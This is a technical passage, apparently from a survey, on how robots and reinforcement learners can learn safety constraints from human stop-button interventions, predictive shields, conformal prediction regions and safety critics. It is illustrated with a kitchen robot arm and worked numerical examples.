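Blocking works only if the danger can still be avoided at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues chose all their catastrophes to meet this condition, so the person only had to notice that something bad was about to happen and did not need to be good at the game. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames before the ball gets past the paddle. In the kitchen, the father can block a knife as it moves towards a hand. But if the robot proposes leaving the knife with its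 handle over the edge of the counter, he can prevent the accident by blocking only if he realises at that point that the child may pull it down later.

Some dangers give no warning. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot gripping a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous. If the policy proposes to open the gripper, a person can reject that action, but they can't stop a wet cup from slipping this way, because the slip isn't an action the policy proposed.

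The robot must also move slowly enough for a person to keep up. The 0.8 seconds from Pong is the average time per judgement in a slowed-down game, and judging a kitchen scene may well take longer. Saunders and colleagues treat 0.1 seconds as the minimum. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 40 centimetres in 0.8 seconds and 5 centimetres in 0.1 seconds.

The arm then needs its own time to stop. With the figures used earlier for the separation distance, it takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.2 seconds to brake, and a reaching hand moves at 2 metres per second the whole time:

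| Distance covered | Person decides in 0.8 s | Person decides in 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, while the person decides | 40 cm | 5 cm |
| Arm, while it reacts and brakes | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Hand, until the arm has stopped | 220 cm | 80 cm |
| Total | 270 cm | 95 cm |

Few kitchens have room to keep everyone 2.7 metres from the robot arm, so a parent with a stop button cannot reliably protect a child who reaches towards the moving arm. Protecting the child requires an automatic distance limit.

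Having the parent judge each proposed motion avoids this race because the arm waits for an answer, but the waiting slows the arm down. If the arm proposes moves of 2 centimetres, each taking 0.04 seconds, a 0.8-second pause before every move cuts its average speed from 50 to about 2.4 centimetres per second. If it proposes motions of a whole metre, each takes 2 seconds and the pause adds only 40%. But a child walking at 1.6 metres per second covers more than 3 metres in those 2 seconds, so the scene that the parent approved may be out of date before the motion ends. In the Atari experiments, the researchers could slow down the whole game, which isn't possible in the physical world.

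### Using a model to see the danger first

Saunders and colleagues suggested using learners with a predictive model of the world to reduce the labelling. Several groups have since tried this, and it has greatly reduced violations but not eliminated them.

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) added a predictive model to the 2017 procedure. The agents crossed small grids to reach a goal while avoiding squares of fire or water. A person blocked bad moves for up to 1,000 steps, and then a blocker took over. The model-based agent caused 7 catastrophes in the fire grid, compared with 54 for a model-free agent that also had a blocker. In the water grid, the numbers were 22 and 157.

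The model also improved the blocker's training data. After 1,000 labelled steps in the water grid, the blocker trained on the model-based agent's moves matched the person's decisions in 89% of test cases, compared with 78% for the blocker trained on the other agent's moves. The better blocker missed no dangerous actions in that test, but the agent it watched still ended up in the water 22 times. Catching every dangerous action in a fixed test set is weak evidence that a blocker will protect an agent that keeps learning and reaching new situations.

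Rahtz and colleagues had people judge predicted events instead of real ones. Contractors first spent 160 hours exploring a simulated 3D arena while trying not to fall off its edge. From these recordings, a network learned to predict what the agent would see after each action. It then generated videos of possible behaviour, and contractors spent another 10 hours drawing curves to rate how good or bad each moment was. A parent could similarly teach a robot arm that a knife hitting a hand is bad by marking a predicted video of it.

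Training this agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, than training an ordinary model-free agent, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case. Only the contractors fell during this agent's training, and they did so while exploring. However, the agent collected only two of the three apples in the arena on average, while the model-free agent collected all three. Rahtz and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much data the method would need for a real task such as loading a dishwasher.

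A predictive model can also block actions in place of a person. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) describes an agent that simulates 512 possible continuations before it acts. If fewer than about 99% of them are predicted to be safe, a cautious backup policy takes over. The unsafe labels came from the state of the game, so nobody had to watch. Violations during training fell from 11,726 to 8,579 in the game Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in Seaquest, with a single training run for each.

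The agent looked about two seconds ahead. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that looking much further with a learned model is difficult because each predicted step builds on the errors of the one before. Two seconds is enough to predict that a robot's arm will hit someone's hand, but far too short to predict an injury from a knife left over the edge of a counter.

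By 2026, this kind of look-ahead was working on real robot arms. In *WAtcher*, the network that controls the arm also predicts what the next short motion will look like, and a small detector compares the predicted result with the current scene. If the motion looks risky, the arm backs off and tries again. The check takes 32 milliseconds, during which an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 1.6 centimetres. In 60 staged runs on a real arm, the system cut the number of hazards from 43 to 6. It raised 3 false alarms in another 60 runs without an obstacle. In simulation, it cut the share of hazardous trials from 27.0% to 10.8%.

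This is much faster than any person, but a blocker that misses 6 hazards in 60 runs is not reliable enough to protect a child. General-purpose AI models do not yet replace labelled examples. Shan and colleagues asked ten of these models, without giving them any examples, whether a motion would cause a hazard. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 50% for guessing and 94.2% for the team's own small detector.

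Yin and colleagues reduced how often a person has to step in by using a model that estimates how likely the operator is to take over at the next step. Training steers the policy away from actions that make a takeover likely. In a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8% of steps at the end of training, compared with 11.3% without the model. The only operator took over when the hand was about to leave its workspace or drop something, so the model learned to predict those two events, not injuries.

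### Asking the person only when it matters

Most of what an overseer sees is harmless, so Saunders and colleagues also proposed calling the person only when the robot comes near something dangerous or unfamiliar. The rule that decides when to call must then catch every such case. Saunders and colleagues note that the person need not always be standing by, because the software can hold back an unfamiliar action until someone has time to judge it. A kitchen arm could leave a strange utensil in the dishwasher and ask about it in the evening.

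The positive result of Plaut and colleagues, in which the rate of asking falls towards zero, depends on how well the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations. They state this assumption exactly. Let $\mu(x, a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the learner takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $\pi(x)$ be the mentor's choice there. Then, for some constant $L$,

$$|\mu(x, \pi(x)) - \mu(x, \pi(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

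If the learner borrows the mentor's advice from an earlier situation $x'$, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. This assumption is reasonable if distance reflects what matters for safety. But if distance is measured in camera pixels, an empty drawer and a drawer with a fingertip on its edge are almost the same. $L$ would then have to be very large, so advice would carry over only between nearly identical images.

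On real robots, researchers have cut the amount of human help considerably, but mostly for purposes other than blocking dangerous actions. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a module that detects when an arm has stopped making progress and steers it back to a more promising position. A person steps in only when that is not enough. Across five tasks, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the average success rate rose from 81% to 88%. However, because the module detects stalled progress, it could miss a danger that arises while the task is going well, such as a child's hand in the path of an arm carrying a knife to a drawer.

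## Working out what an intervention says about danger

A stop in the kitchen arm's log can have several causes. The father may have pressed the button because the arm had a knife near the child, was slow with a fork, or was knocking bowls together. He may also have pressed it because the arm dropped a glass the day before and he no longer trusts it, or because he wants the mugs on the other shelf. A safety constraint should reflect the danger from the knife and perhaps his distrust, but not the arm's slowness or his choice of shelf. To separate these reasons, engineers need some idea of when and why people intervene.

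### When people step in

Many methods for learning from interventions assume that people react to single bad actions. *RLIF* (2023), for example, simulates a supervisor who steps in with a fixed probability, such as 95%, whenever the robot's action is worse than the supervisor's own choice by more than a set margin.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) compared this assumption with real behaviour in *Q-OIL*, then built a training method on the results. Eight people with some experience of steering robots supervised a simulated arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. To score the steps, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its value function $V^*(s)$, which is higher when state $s$ is closer to completion of the task.

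The arm's individual actions turned out to be about as good just before a takeover as at other times. What differed was the progress over the last $k$ steps,

$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}),$$

which was usually flat or negative before someone took over. People stepped in when the arm had been getting nowhere for a while.

Stalled progress is still a weak predictor of interventions. A rule based on it caught 61% of the intervention steps in held-out data, but only 17.5% of the steps it flagged were interventions. The rule based on single bad actions caught 45%, and 11.4% of its flags were correct. Flagging steps at random, as often as interventions occurred, scored 8.4% on both measures.

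The corrections were unreliable too. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and 30.1% of the periods of human control left the arm further from its goal than before. Some of this may reflect a difference in method, since a person might grasp an object from the left where the trained policy prefers the right. Either way, a learner should not treat every correction as proof that the robot's action was bad.

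These tasks used a simulated gripper and involved almost no danger. The researchers had also told participants to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so it is unsurprising that takeovers followed stalled progress. The study is a good reason not to treat every takeover as a safety label, but it is poor evidence about what a parent does when a blade approaches a child.

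### Updating the probability of danger after a stop

A stop can still be useful evidence if engineers treat it as a clue. Bayes' rule gives the probability of danger after a stop:

$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{stop}) = \frac{P(\text{stop} \mid \text{danger})\,P(\text{danger})}{P(\text{stop})}.$$

Suppose 2% of the arm's motions are dangerous, 10% are merely slow, and the rest are neither. A parent who is watching stops 80% of the dangerous motions, 30% of the slow ones and 1% of the others. These figures are invented, but a manufacturer could estimate the real ones by having reviewers watch a sample of recordings.

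| Motion | Before the stop | Chance of a stop | Both together | After the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 2% | 80% | 1.60% | 29% |
| Merely slow | 10% | 30% | 3.00% | 55% |
| Neither | 88% | 1% | 0.88% | 16% |

The stop raises the probability of danger from 2% to 29%. Slowness is still the more likely explanation, so a learner that labelled every stopped motion as dangerous would be wrong 71% of the time. A better label for this motion is its probability of danger, 0.29.

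The probability that a stop indicates danger depends on the scene. If the arm is holding a knife and the child is within a metre, 10% of its motions might be dangerous. If another 10% are slow and the remaining 80% are neither, the same stop indicates danger with a probability of 68%. This is one reason to record what the arm was holding and who was nearby.

The probability that a person will stop the robot is hard to estimate because it depends on how that person judges danger. Researchers have modelled this judgement in several ways.

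### A person with a safety margin in mind

In *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee (2020) presents a model developed with David McPherson and other colleagues. The model assumes that a supervisor mentally simulates where the robot is heading and intervenes when the robot leaves an internal "safe set".

For any state $x$, let $V(x)$ be the closest the robot will come to an obstacle if it does its best to avoid it from then on. A negative value means that a collision is already unavoidable. The supervisor has a personal version of this function, $V_H$, based on what they believe about the robot's steering and brakes. They intervene when $V_H$ falls to some margin $\mu$, give or take some random error:

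$$V_H(x_i) \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2),$$

where $x_i$ is the state at the $i$-th stop. For a given guess at $V_H$, the most likely margin is the average of the values at the $p$ recorded stops, and the most likely $\sigma^2$ is their variance. Putting both back into the likelihood gives

$$L = (2\pi e\,\hat\sigma^2)^{-p/2},$$

which is largest when $\hat\sigma^2$ is smallest. So the software can try a library of possible beliefs about the robot and keep the one under which the person's stops have the most consistent margin.

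Suppose the mother in the kitchen stops the arm three times as it carries a knife towards a resting hand. The arm reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, as before. The margin is the gap between the knife and the hand when she intervenes, minus the distance the arm needs to halt.

| Arm speed | Gap when she stops it | Margin with the real brakes | Margin if the brakes were half as strong |
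|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 26 cm | 22 cm | 21 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 34 cm | 24 cm | 19 cm |
| 1 m/s | 71 cm | 41 cm | 21 cm |

The last column is much more consistent. The best explanation is that she wants about 20 centimetres to spare and thinks the brakes are half as strong as they are. A fixed distance threshold cannot explain her stops, because the gaps range from 26 to 71 centimetres.

The result describes the danger that the supervisor perceives, so an arm that respects her margin will slow down earlier than physics requires. This can still be worthwhile because it spares her unnecessary stops. Scobee tested this with simulated cars that failed to notice one obstacle in five. Participants had to remove an obstacle whenever they thought a car had not seen it. When the cars turned away at the last physically safe moment, people intervened unnecessarily about 12.5 times per trial. With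 a margin fitted to each person's earlier stops, this fell to 7.3. Treating every obstacle as twice its size reduced it to 4.7, but the difference between the last two results was not statistically significant, so fitting each person's margin had no clear advantage over using a generous fixed one.

The model also assumes that every stop is about a collision. If the mother stops the arm because it is slow with a fork, with her hand 2 metres away and the arm moving at 0.25 metres per second, the assumed margin for that stop is 195 centimetres. Adding it to the last column raises the average from about 20 to 64 centimetres. The method is also designed to make the robot more cautious, never less. Scobee excluded participants whose fitted margins would have been less cautious than the physics allowed, but a parent in a kitchen may habitually stop the arm too late.

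### A person who responds to expected danger

Instead of a fixed boundary, Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, use a probability of stopping that rises with the danger the person expects:

$$P(\text{stop} \mid s, \pi) = 1 - e^{-\alpha D(s)}, \qquad D(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s, \pi\Big].$$

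Here $c(s_t, a_t)$ is the danger of an action taken $t$ steps from now, $\pi$ is the policy the person believes the robot is following, and $\alpha$ describes how readily the person stops the robot. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much future dangers count.

Suppose the arm acts ten times a second and will hit a hand in one second, an event with danger 3. For a parent with $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.98$, the expected danger is $3 \times 0.98^{10} = 2.45$, and the chance that the parent stops the arm now is 91%. For a parent with the same $\alpha$ but $\gamma = 0.8$, the expected danger is 0.32 and the chance is 28%. The second parent looks less far ahead, but may be just as concerned about the child.

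Distrust affects interventions through $\pi$. If the arm dropped a glass yesterday, the father may expect it to drop another and stop it in a state he would have ignored last week. Because the robot's reputation can affect whether he stops it in a given state, the log should record which version of the policy was running.

The software starts with a prior belief about $c$ and uses Bayes' rule to find which dangers would best explain when the person did and did not press the button. In a simulated world with five hazards, an agent trained this way collected about five times as much reward as the best agent without feedback. The feedback came from software that followed the formula exactly, so the result shows that the inference works when the model of the person is right.

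It is less clear whether the model is right for people. The researchers asked 100 volunteers when they would stop an agent in recorded videos, then compared the answers with the model's stop times for four of the videos. In three of the four, at least one setting of $\gamma$ gave a time close to the median answer. This test is lenient because it counts the best of several settings for each video.

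### A person who tolerates anything good enough

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, avoid modelling the person's reasoning in such detail. They train a score $Q(s,a)$, higher for worse actions, and turn the person's behaviour into bounds on it. With a threshold $B$,

$$Q(s,a) \le B$$

for actions that the person let pass, and

$$Q(s,a) > B$$

for actions shortly before a takeover. While the person is steering, their chosen action must also score lower than every alternative $a'$, so $Q(s,a) < Q(s,a')$.

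Training penalises a score $Q$ only by the amount that it breaks a bound $B$. Suppose $B$ is 0 and the arm gives a score of 0.3 to carrying a plate past the mother, but she doesn't react. The penalty is $\max(0, Q - B) = 0.3$, and training lowers the score until it reaches 0 and the penalty ends. Her lack of reaction means only that the motion was good enough, and a better route may well exist. Before a takeover, the penalty is $\max(0, B - Q)$, so training raises the score instead.

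A stop button alone gives enough information to set the bounds on good and bad actions. Spencer and colleagues also used the human's corrections, and trained a small car to take a right-hand corner without collisions after 311 steps of human control. A method that copied only the corrections needed 223 steps, but its car kept weaving because it had learned mainly from abrupt recoveries.

The driver had instructions to intervene for collisions and for jerky steering, so a wobble and an imminent crash both ended up above $B$. That is fine for teaching good driving, but the kitchen arm's safety constraint would need a separate score trained only on stops made because of danger.

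The person's interventions also have to be consistent. In a simulated racing game, the software acting as the expert often judged similar-looking states very differently, and the learner's performance levelled off. Two parents who disagree about how close is too close would probably cause the same problem, unless the log records which of them pressed the button.

### Learning from the absence of a stop

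Suppose the father goes to answer the door, and while he is away the arm carries six knives past the child. Nobody presses stop.

Scobee's fit is unaffected because it uses only the states in which someone intervened, so it also leaves out the evidence from the many evenings when the father watched closely and saw nothing wrong.

Poletti and colleagues store stretches without a stop as safe data. Under their model, each moment without a stop has probability $e^{-\alpha D}$. If a knife trip had an expected danger $D$ of 0.5, and each trip counted as one observation with $\alpha = 1$, six trips without a stop would have a probability of $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. Observing six such trips would make an expected danger of 0.5 about twenty times less likely relative to zero danger. Under the bounds of Spencer and colleagues, all six trips count as good enough.

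A robot can also learn a lot from the times when people do not intervene, provided somebody was watching. To use this information, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model when people intervene, and report that a handful of interventions is then enough to learn a policy.

In the earlier Bayesian example, the absence of a stop lowers the probability of danger from 2% to 0.4% if the parent watches every motion, but only to 1.2% if the parent watches half of them. A camera could record whether an adult was facing the arm, and the software could ignore the absence of a stop when no adult was.

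### Labels that arrive late

People need time to notice a danger and reach the stop button, so the robot may be in a harmless state by the time they press it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) ignores this delay in its theory, which assumes that the chance of an intervention depends only on the current state and action, but its experiments include reaction delays.

Imagine that the arm swings a knife close to the child's hand for half a second, then moves on towards the drawer. The father presses stop half a second after the blade has passed. With ten records per second, five records show real danger, and the last of them is half a second old when he presses. The software can label different stretches before the stop as dangerous:

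| Stretch labelled dangerous | Dangerous records caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The last record | 0 of 5 | 1 |
| The last 0.5 seconds | 0 of 5 | 5 |
| The last 1 second | 5 of 5 | 5 |
| The last 3 seconds | 5 of 5 | 25 |

If only the last record is labelled dangerous, the arm learns that moving towards the drawer is dangerous and that swinging a knife past a hand is safe. A one-second window labels all the dangerous records correctly but also labels five safe ones as dangerous. A three-second window would also cover the danger when people react more slowly, but most of its labels are wrong, and the arm may learn that lifting a knife out of the rack is dangerous.

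Some of these errors cancel out over many recordings. The arm lifts knives from the rack every day without anyone stopping it, so a classifier trained on all the recordings will give the lift a low probability of danger. The classifier can't learn that a movement is harmless if that movement happens to occur only before dangerous ones.

Spencer and colleagues labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, which was about 3 metres of driving. They chose this window because the car planned 15 steps ahead, and the window lasted much longer than a person's reaction time. But Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found that people supervising simulated cars sometimes saw a mistake developing and deliberately waited to see whether the car would recover. Supervisors may do this more as a robot improves and they come to trust it, so a window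 that is long enough at first may later be too short.

When Zhu and colleagues labelled all 30 steps before a takeover as bad, the results were poor because the stretch contained both good and bad actions. They instead asked the supervisor to rate afterwards how late each intervention had been:

| Code | Situation when the person took over |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown |
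| 2 | A serious mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within 10 steps |
| 3 | A critical state, in which only immediate action could save the run |
| 4 | A crash had happened, or the person could no longer prevent the run from ending |

The codes allow the software to compare whole stretches of driving. A stretch that ended in a takeover with code 3 should have a higher total cost than a quiet stretch in which the person was applying a threshold of 3 or lower. If $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the summed costs of two stretches, the model gives the probability that stretch $i$ is the worse one as

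$$P(i \text{ worse than } j) = \frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i} + e^{C_j}}.$$

Total costs of 3 and 1, for example, give a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the cost of each action until these probabilities fit the observed comparisons. An action that often appears before takeovers and rarely in quiet stretches gets a high cost, so nobody has to identify the exact moment when things went wrong.

On a simulated highway, 34% of runs with this method ended in a crash or another driving violation, compared with 85% for a method that copied only the corrections. Spencer and colleagues' approach, which treats driving without interventions as good, failed in every run. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the supervisor's codes with rougher codes, their method's failure rate rose to 58%. Its advantage over Spencer and colleagues' approach was much smaller at a roundabout (24% against 30%) and an intersection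 (40% against 44%). The highway runs also used more than 2,200 interventions, far more than one family would want to supply.

These codes measure how late the intervention was, but they do not separate danger from other problems. Code 2 also covers a car that slows down a lot or misses a clear opportunity to finish. A kitchen log needs to record both how late the stop was and the reason for it.

Much of this difficulty disappears when the arm shows a proposed motion and waits for approval, because the father's rejection applies to the motion on the screen, however long he takes to decide.

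### Finding out the reason

The easiest remedy is to tell overseers what a stop is for. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, did this while training a simulated arm to fit windows into walls. The operator could make "safety takeovers" to prevent the window from getting badly stuck, or occasional "coverage interventions" to show the robot a rare but useful situation. The operator was not supposed to step in when the robot was only mildly inefficient. The operator needed to take control for only 12 to 15 minutes in three hours of training.

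The study defined safety in terms of the task. The operator's cues included stalled progress and repeated attempts at insertion, and the main concern was a jammed window rather than an injured person. The study also had only one operator, who followed the protocol throughout. A family would need a narrower rule, such as "press stop only if someone could get hurt".

In the Bayesian example, suppose this rule cuts the chance of a stop from 30% to 2% for slow motions and from 1% to 0.2% for the others. The probability that a stop means danger would then rise from 29% to 81%. But the rule could also make the parents hesitate. If they stopped only 60% of dangerous motions instead of 80%, that probability would still be 76%, so the labels would look almost as good, but the share of dangerous motions that nobody stopped would double from 20% to 40%.

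Separate buttons for danger and for everything else also force people to choose a reason while the arm is still moving. It is safer to have one large stop button and ask for the reason once the arm has stopped. The screen could offer a few choices, such as "someone could get hurt", "something could break", "too slow" and "I wanted it done differently". Zhu and colleagues note that supervisors can give their delay codes after all the data has been collected, so the parents could answer in the evening while watching the recording.

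Even imperfect answers help a lot. Suppose the parents choose "someone could get hurt" after 90% of stops for dangerous motions, 5% of stops for slow ones and 10% of other stops. If they have no special instructions about when to press stop, that answer raises the probability that the motion was dangerous from 29% to 86%. The answer is still the parent's opinion, and it takes a separate test to find out whether the motion would have injured anyone.

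A button press does not identify exactly what was dangerous. If a father presses a button to stop a robot arm from carrying a knife above his child's head, the problem might be the knife, the height, the speed or the child, and the arm could learn to avoid any of them. He can remove the ambiguity by saying something like "never carry anything sharp over her chair."

*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a person's instructions, such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape", into constraints for a wheeled robot. A vision-language model, which connects images with text, finds the area in the camera image and draws a box around it. The software projects the box onto the floor plan, adds it to the places the robot must not enter, and recalculates the positions from which the robot could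 no longer avoid entering them. Of the three methods tested on a real robot, only this one avoided both the taped area and the ordinary obstacles.

The size of the forbidden area depended on precise wording. In a simulated living room with a workout corner, "floor mat and weights" produced a forbidden area 0.83 times the size of the real one, while "exercise station" produced one about four times too large. Similarly, a parent who says "keep away from the table" might close off half the kitchen.

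Recalculating also took about 3 seconds in one of the simulations, and the robot could not avoid the area completely when the instruction came too late. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in 3 seconds, so people still need the stop button, though they can use spoken feedback to explain why they pressed it.

Verbal instructions do not necessarily distinguish danger from preference either. One test instruction was to keep off an expensive rug, and the system treated the rug as something the robot must never touch, just like a wall. If the mother says "not on that shelf", the arm still has to determine whether the shelf is unsafe or she prefers the mugs somewhere else.

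## Turning recorded events into a constraint the robot obeys

Once engineers have separated the stops made for danger from those made because the arm was slow with the forks, they have a list of dangerous moments. The position of the hand, the knife and the arm's speed will always differ a little from those on the list, so the unsafe set must also include similar situations, and someone has to decide how similar. The methods differ mainly in how many events they need, from one to several thousand.

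### A region around the flagged states

The simplest approach is to treat any state close to a flagged one as dangerous. To decide how close, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, use a statistical method that derives a limit with a known error rate from past examples. It works as follows:

1. A person watches the robot's policy run many times, usually in simulation, and ends a run as soon as it looks unsafe. The last state of each ended run is a flagged state, and there are $N$ of them.
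2. The software measures the distance from each flagged state to the nearest other flagged state.
3. It sorts these $N$ distances and takes the $k$-th smallest as the radius $r$, where $k = \lceil (1-\varepsilon)(N+1) \rceil$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the miss rate that the engineers accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. While the robot works, the software scores each new state $x$ by its distance to the nearest flagged state $x_i$, and raises an alarm if the score is no larger than the radius:

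$$s(x) = \min_i d(x_i, x) \le r.$$

The unsafe set is therefore a ball of radius $r$ around every flagged state. With 25 flagged states and a miss rate of 10%, $k = \lceil 0.9 \times 26 \rceil = 24$, so the radius is the second-largest of the 25 distances. Suppose the person then flags a 26th state. If all 26 come from the same process, the new state's distance is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 26, so the chance that it ranks among the lowest 24 is 24 in 26, or about 92%, which meets the 90% target.

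For a miss rate of 1%, the formula gives $k = \lceil 0.99 \times 26 \rceil = 26$, but there are only 25 distances. The lowest miss rate that $N$ flagged states can support is $1/(N+1)$, so a 1% miss rate requires at least 99 of them.

An isolated event can make the region much larger. Suppose the parents stopped the arm nine times while it was carrying a knife over the counter, and the software compares only the knife's position. Eight of the stops were within 5 centimetres of another stop, and the ninth was 40 centimetres from the nearest other stop. At a miss rate of 10%, $k$ is 9, and the radius around all nine positions is 40 centimetres. At 20%, $k$ is 8, and the radius is at most 5 centimetres.

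Recordings of uneventful runs help to keep the region small. The software can subtract the distance to the nearest safe state $y_j$ from the score:

$$s(x) = \min_i d(x_i, x) - \min_j d(y_j, x).$$

A position 10 centimetres from a stop then scores 8 if it is 2 centimetres from an uneventful trip, but −20, which is much more suspicious, if the nearest uneventful trip is 30 centimetres away. The rule for choosing the threshold and the guarantee stay the same, but there are fewer false alarms.

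Feldman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-rotor drone. Its controller did not know where the obstacles were and crashed in 52% of runs. They used 25 crashes as flagged states and accepted a miss rate of 20%. With the alarm on, none of 50 test flights ended in a collision, though the alarm went off often.

The method also works with camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that looked likely to miss it. The software reduced each image to 400 numbers and used those to measure the distance between images. Over 20 repeats, each using 30 of the stopped flights, the average miss rate stayed below each level the researchers set.

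For tests with a real quadcopter, a researcher reviewed 100 simulated flights and flagged 52 for reasons such as passing too close above a table or flying through a ladder instead of around it. In 30 real flights with the resulting region, the drone stayed higher above the table and did not fly through the ladder.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee concerns what the person would flag. Suppose the father would flag only half of the motions that could injure someone. A region that contains 90% of what he would flag may then contain as little as 45% of the dangerous motions. If he never thinks to flag a knife left with its handle over the edge of the counter, the region will not include that state, and the guarantee will still hold.

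The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible sets of 25 flagged states, so a family with an unlucky set may get a higher miss rate. It doesn't limit false alarms either, because a region that covered the whole kitchen would satisfy it by missing nothing.

Finally, the robot must keep the same policy. A retrained arm makes different mistakes, and the old flagged states may be nowhere near them. If $d$ is the total variation distance between the old and new mistakes, meaning the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, the chance of an alarm at a new mistake is at least

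$$1 - \varepsilon - \frac{N}{N+1}(2d - d^2).$$

With 25 flagged states, a miss rate of 10% and $d = 0.2$, the guaranteed share drops from 90% to 55%.

The loss is smaller when the data contain some examples of every kind of mistake. Feldman and colleagues built one region from flights that all started in one half of a room. The miss rate rose steeply as more test flights started in the other half, where the drone hit different obstacles. When a quarter of the flights used to build the region came from the other half, the miss rate stayed near the intended 5% for every mixture of starting points in the test flights. For the kitchen arm, a few flagged states with glasses and jugs may therefore help more than another twenty with knives.

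Two parents with different standards also break the assumption that all flagged states come from one process. The engineers can build a region from each parent's stops and check whether it covers the other parent's stops. If it doesn't, they can have the arm avoid both regions.

### A critic that traces violations back to their causes

A region recognises states that resemble trouble. A safety critic can also recognise states that lead to trouble, because it learns from the order in which things happened. Its training data are recorded steps, each with a signal $c_t$ that is 1 if a violation occurred at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The violation can be any precursor, such as a force above a limit or a stop for danger. Training adjusts the critic's estimate $Q$ until it satisfies

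$$Q(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 - c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\big].$$

If the step is itself a violation, its value is 1, and whatever follows doesn't matter. Otherwise its value is the average value of the next step, reduced by a discount $\gamma$ below 1. This equation is called a Bellman backup, and repeating it carries a single event backwards through the recording. In this example, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the father stops the arm as a knife comes close to the child:

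| Moment | After 1 pass | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm turns towards the counter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| The knife crosses the counter | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The knife nears the child's hand | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The father stops the arm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The arm also turns towards the counter on many harmless trips. If only one trip in ten continues towards the hand and the others end safely, the critic's value for turning settles at 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.81, or about 0.07. But the critic doesn't correct for a slow reaction, so engineers still have to move a late label back to the moment of danger.

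Discounting makes the value lower than the actual probability of a violation, and the difference grows with the delay. At ten steps per second and a discount of 0.99, an injury certain to happen in ten minutes adds almost nothing. This critic therefore assigns almost no risk to the knife handle over the edge of the counter, even if the recording includes the moment when the child pulls it down.

In *Bresa*, Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani (2025) trained a critic to estimate the risk of a safety violation as a robot arm pushes a peg through a maze by touch alone. A violation was any contact force above 30 newtons. Earlier systems ran the critic once per action, but an action of up to 3 centimetres can go wrong halfway through. Bresa splits each action into small movements and runs the critic before every one. If the estimated risk exceeds 0.45, a separate recovery policy takes over.

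The critic's initial training data consisted of 50,000 simulated steps, of which 6,034 were violations. The data had to include many small movements, because a critic trained mostly on large ones learned poorly. Over 500 training runs in simulation, the arm with reflexes reached the end of the maze 82 times on average and exceeded the force limit 166 times. With only one check per action, the arm reached the end 11 times and exceeded the limit 271 times.

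That is a lot of violations for a method meant to prevent them. The best trained version did much better, with 2 violations in 200 simulated runs. After further training, it completed all 10 runs on a real arm without a violation, but with so few runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

The discount factor in the maze was 0.675, so the critic gives little weight to violations more than a couple of actions away. An action that is certain to cause a violation two actions later scores 0.675², or 0.456, which is just above the threshold. If the violation comes three actions later, the score is only 0.31, so the arm carries on. This is reasonable for contact with a wall, where the arm can back off quickly, but a heavy arm moving fast would have to begin braking earlier.

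### A critic that recognises unfamiliar situations

A critic gives an estimate for every action, including actions unlike anything in its training data. It may assign a low risk to carrying a potato peeler simply because it has never seen one. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, address this with a critic that also estimates how much evidence it has. For each action, the network outputs four numbers, $m$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, from which the software calculates

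$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}.$$

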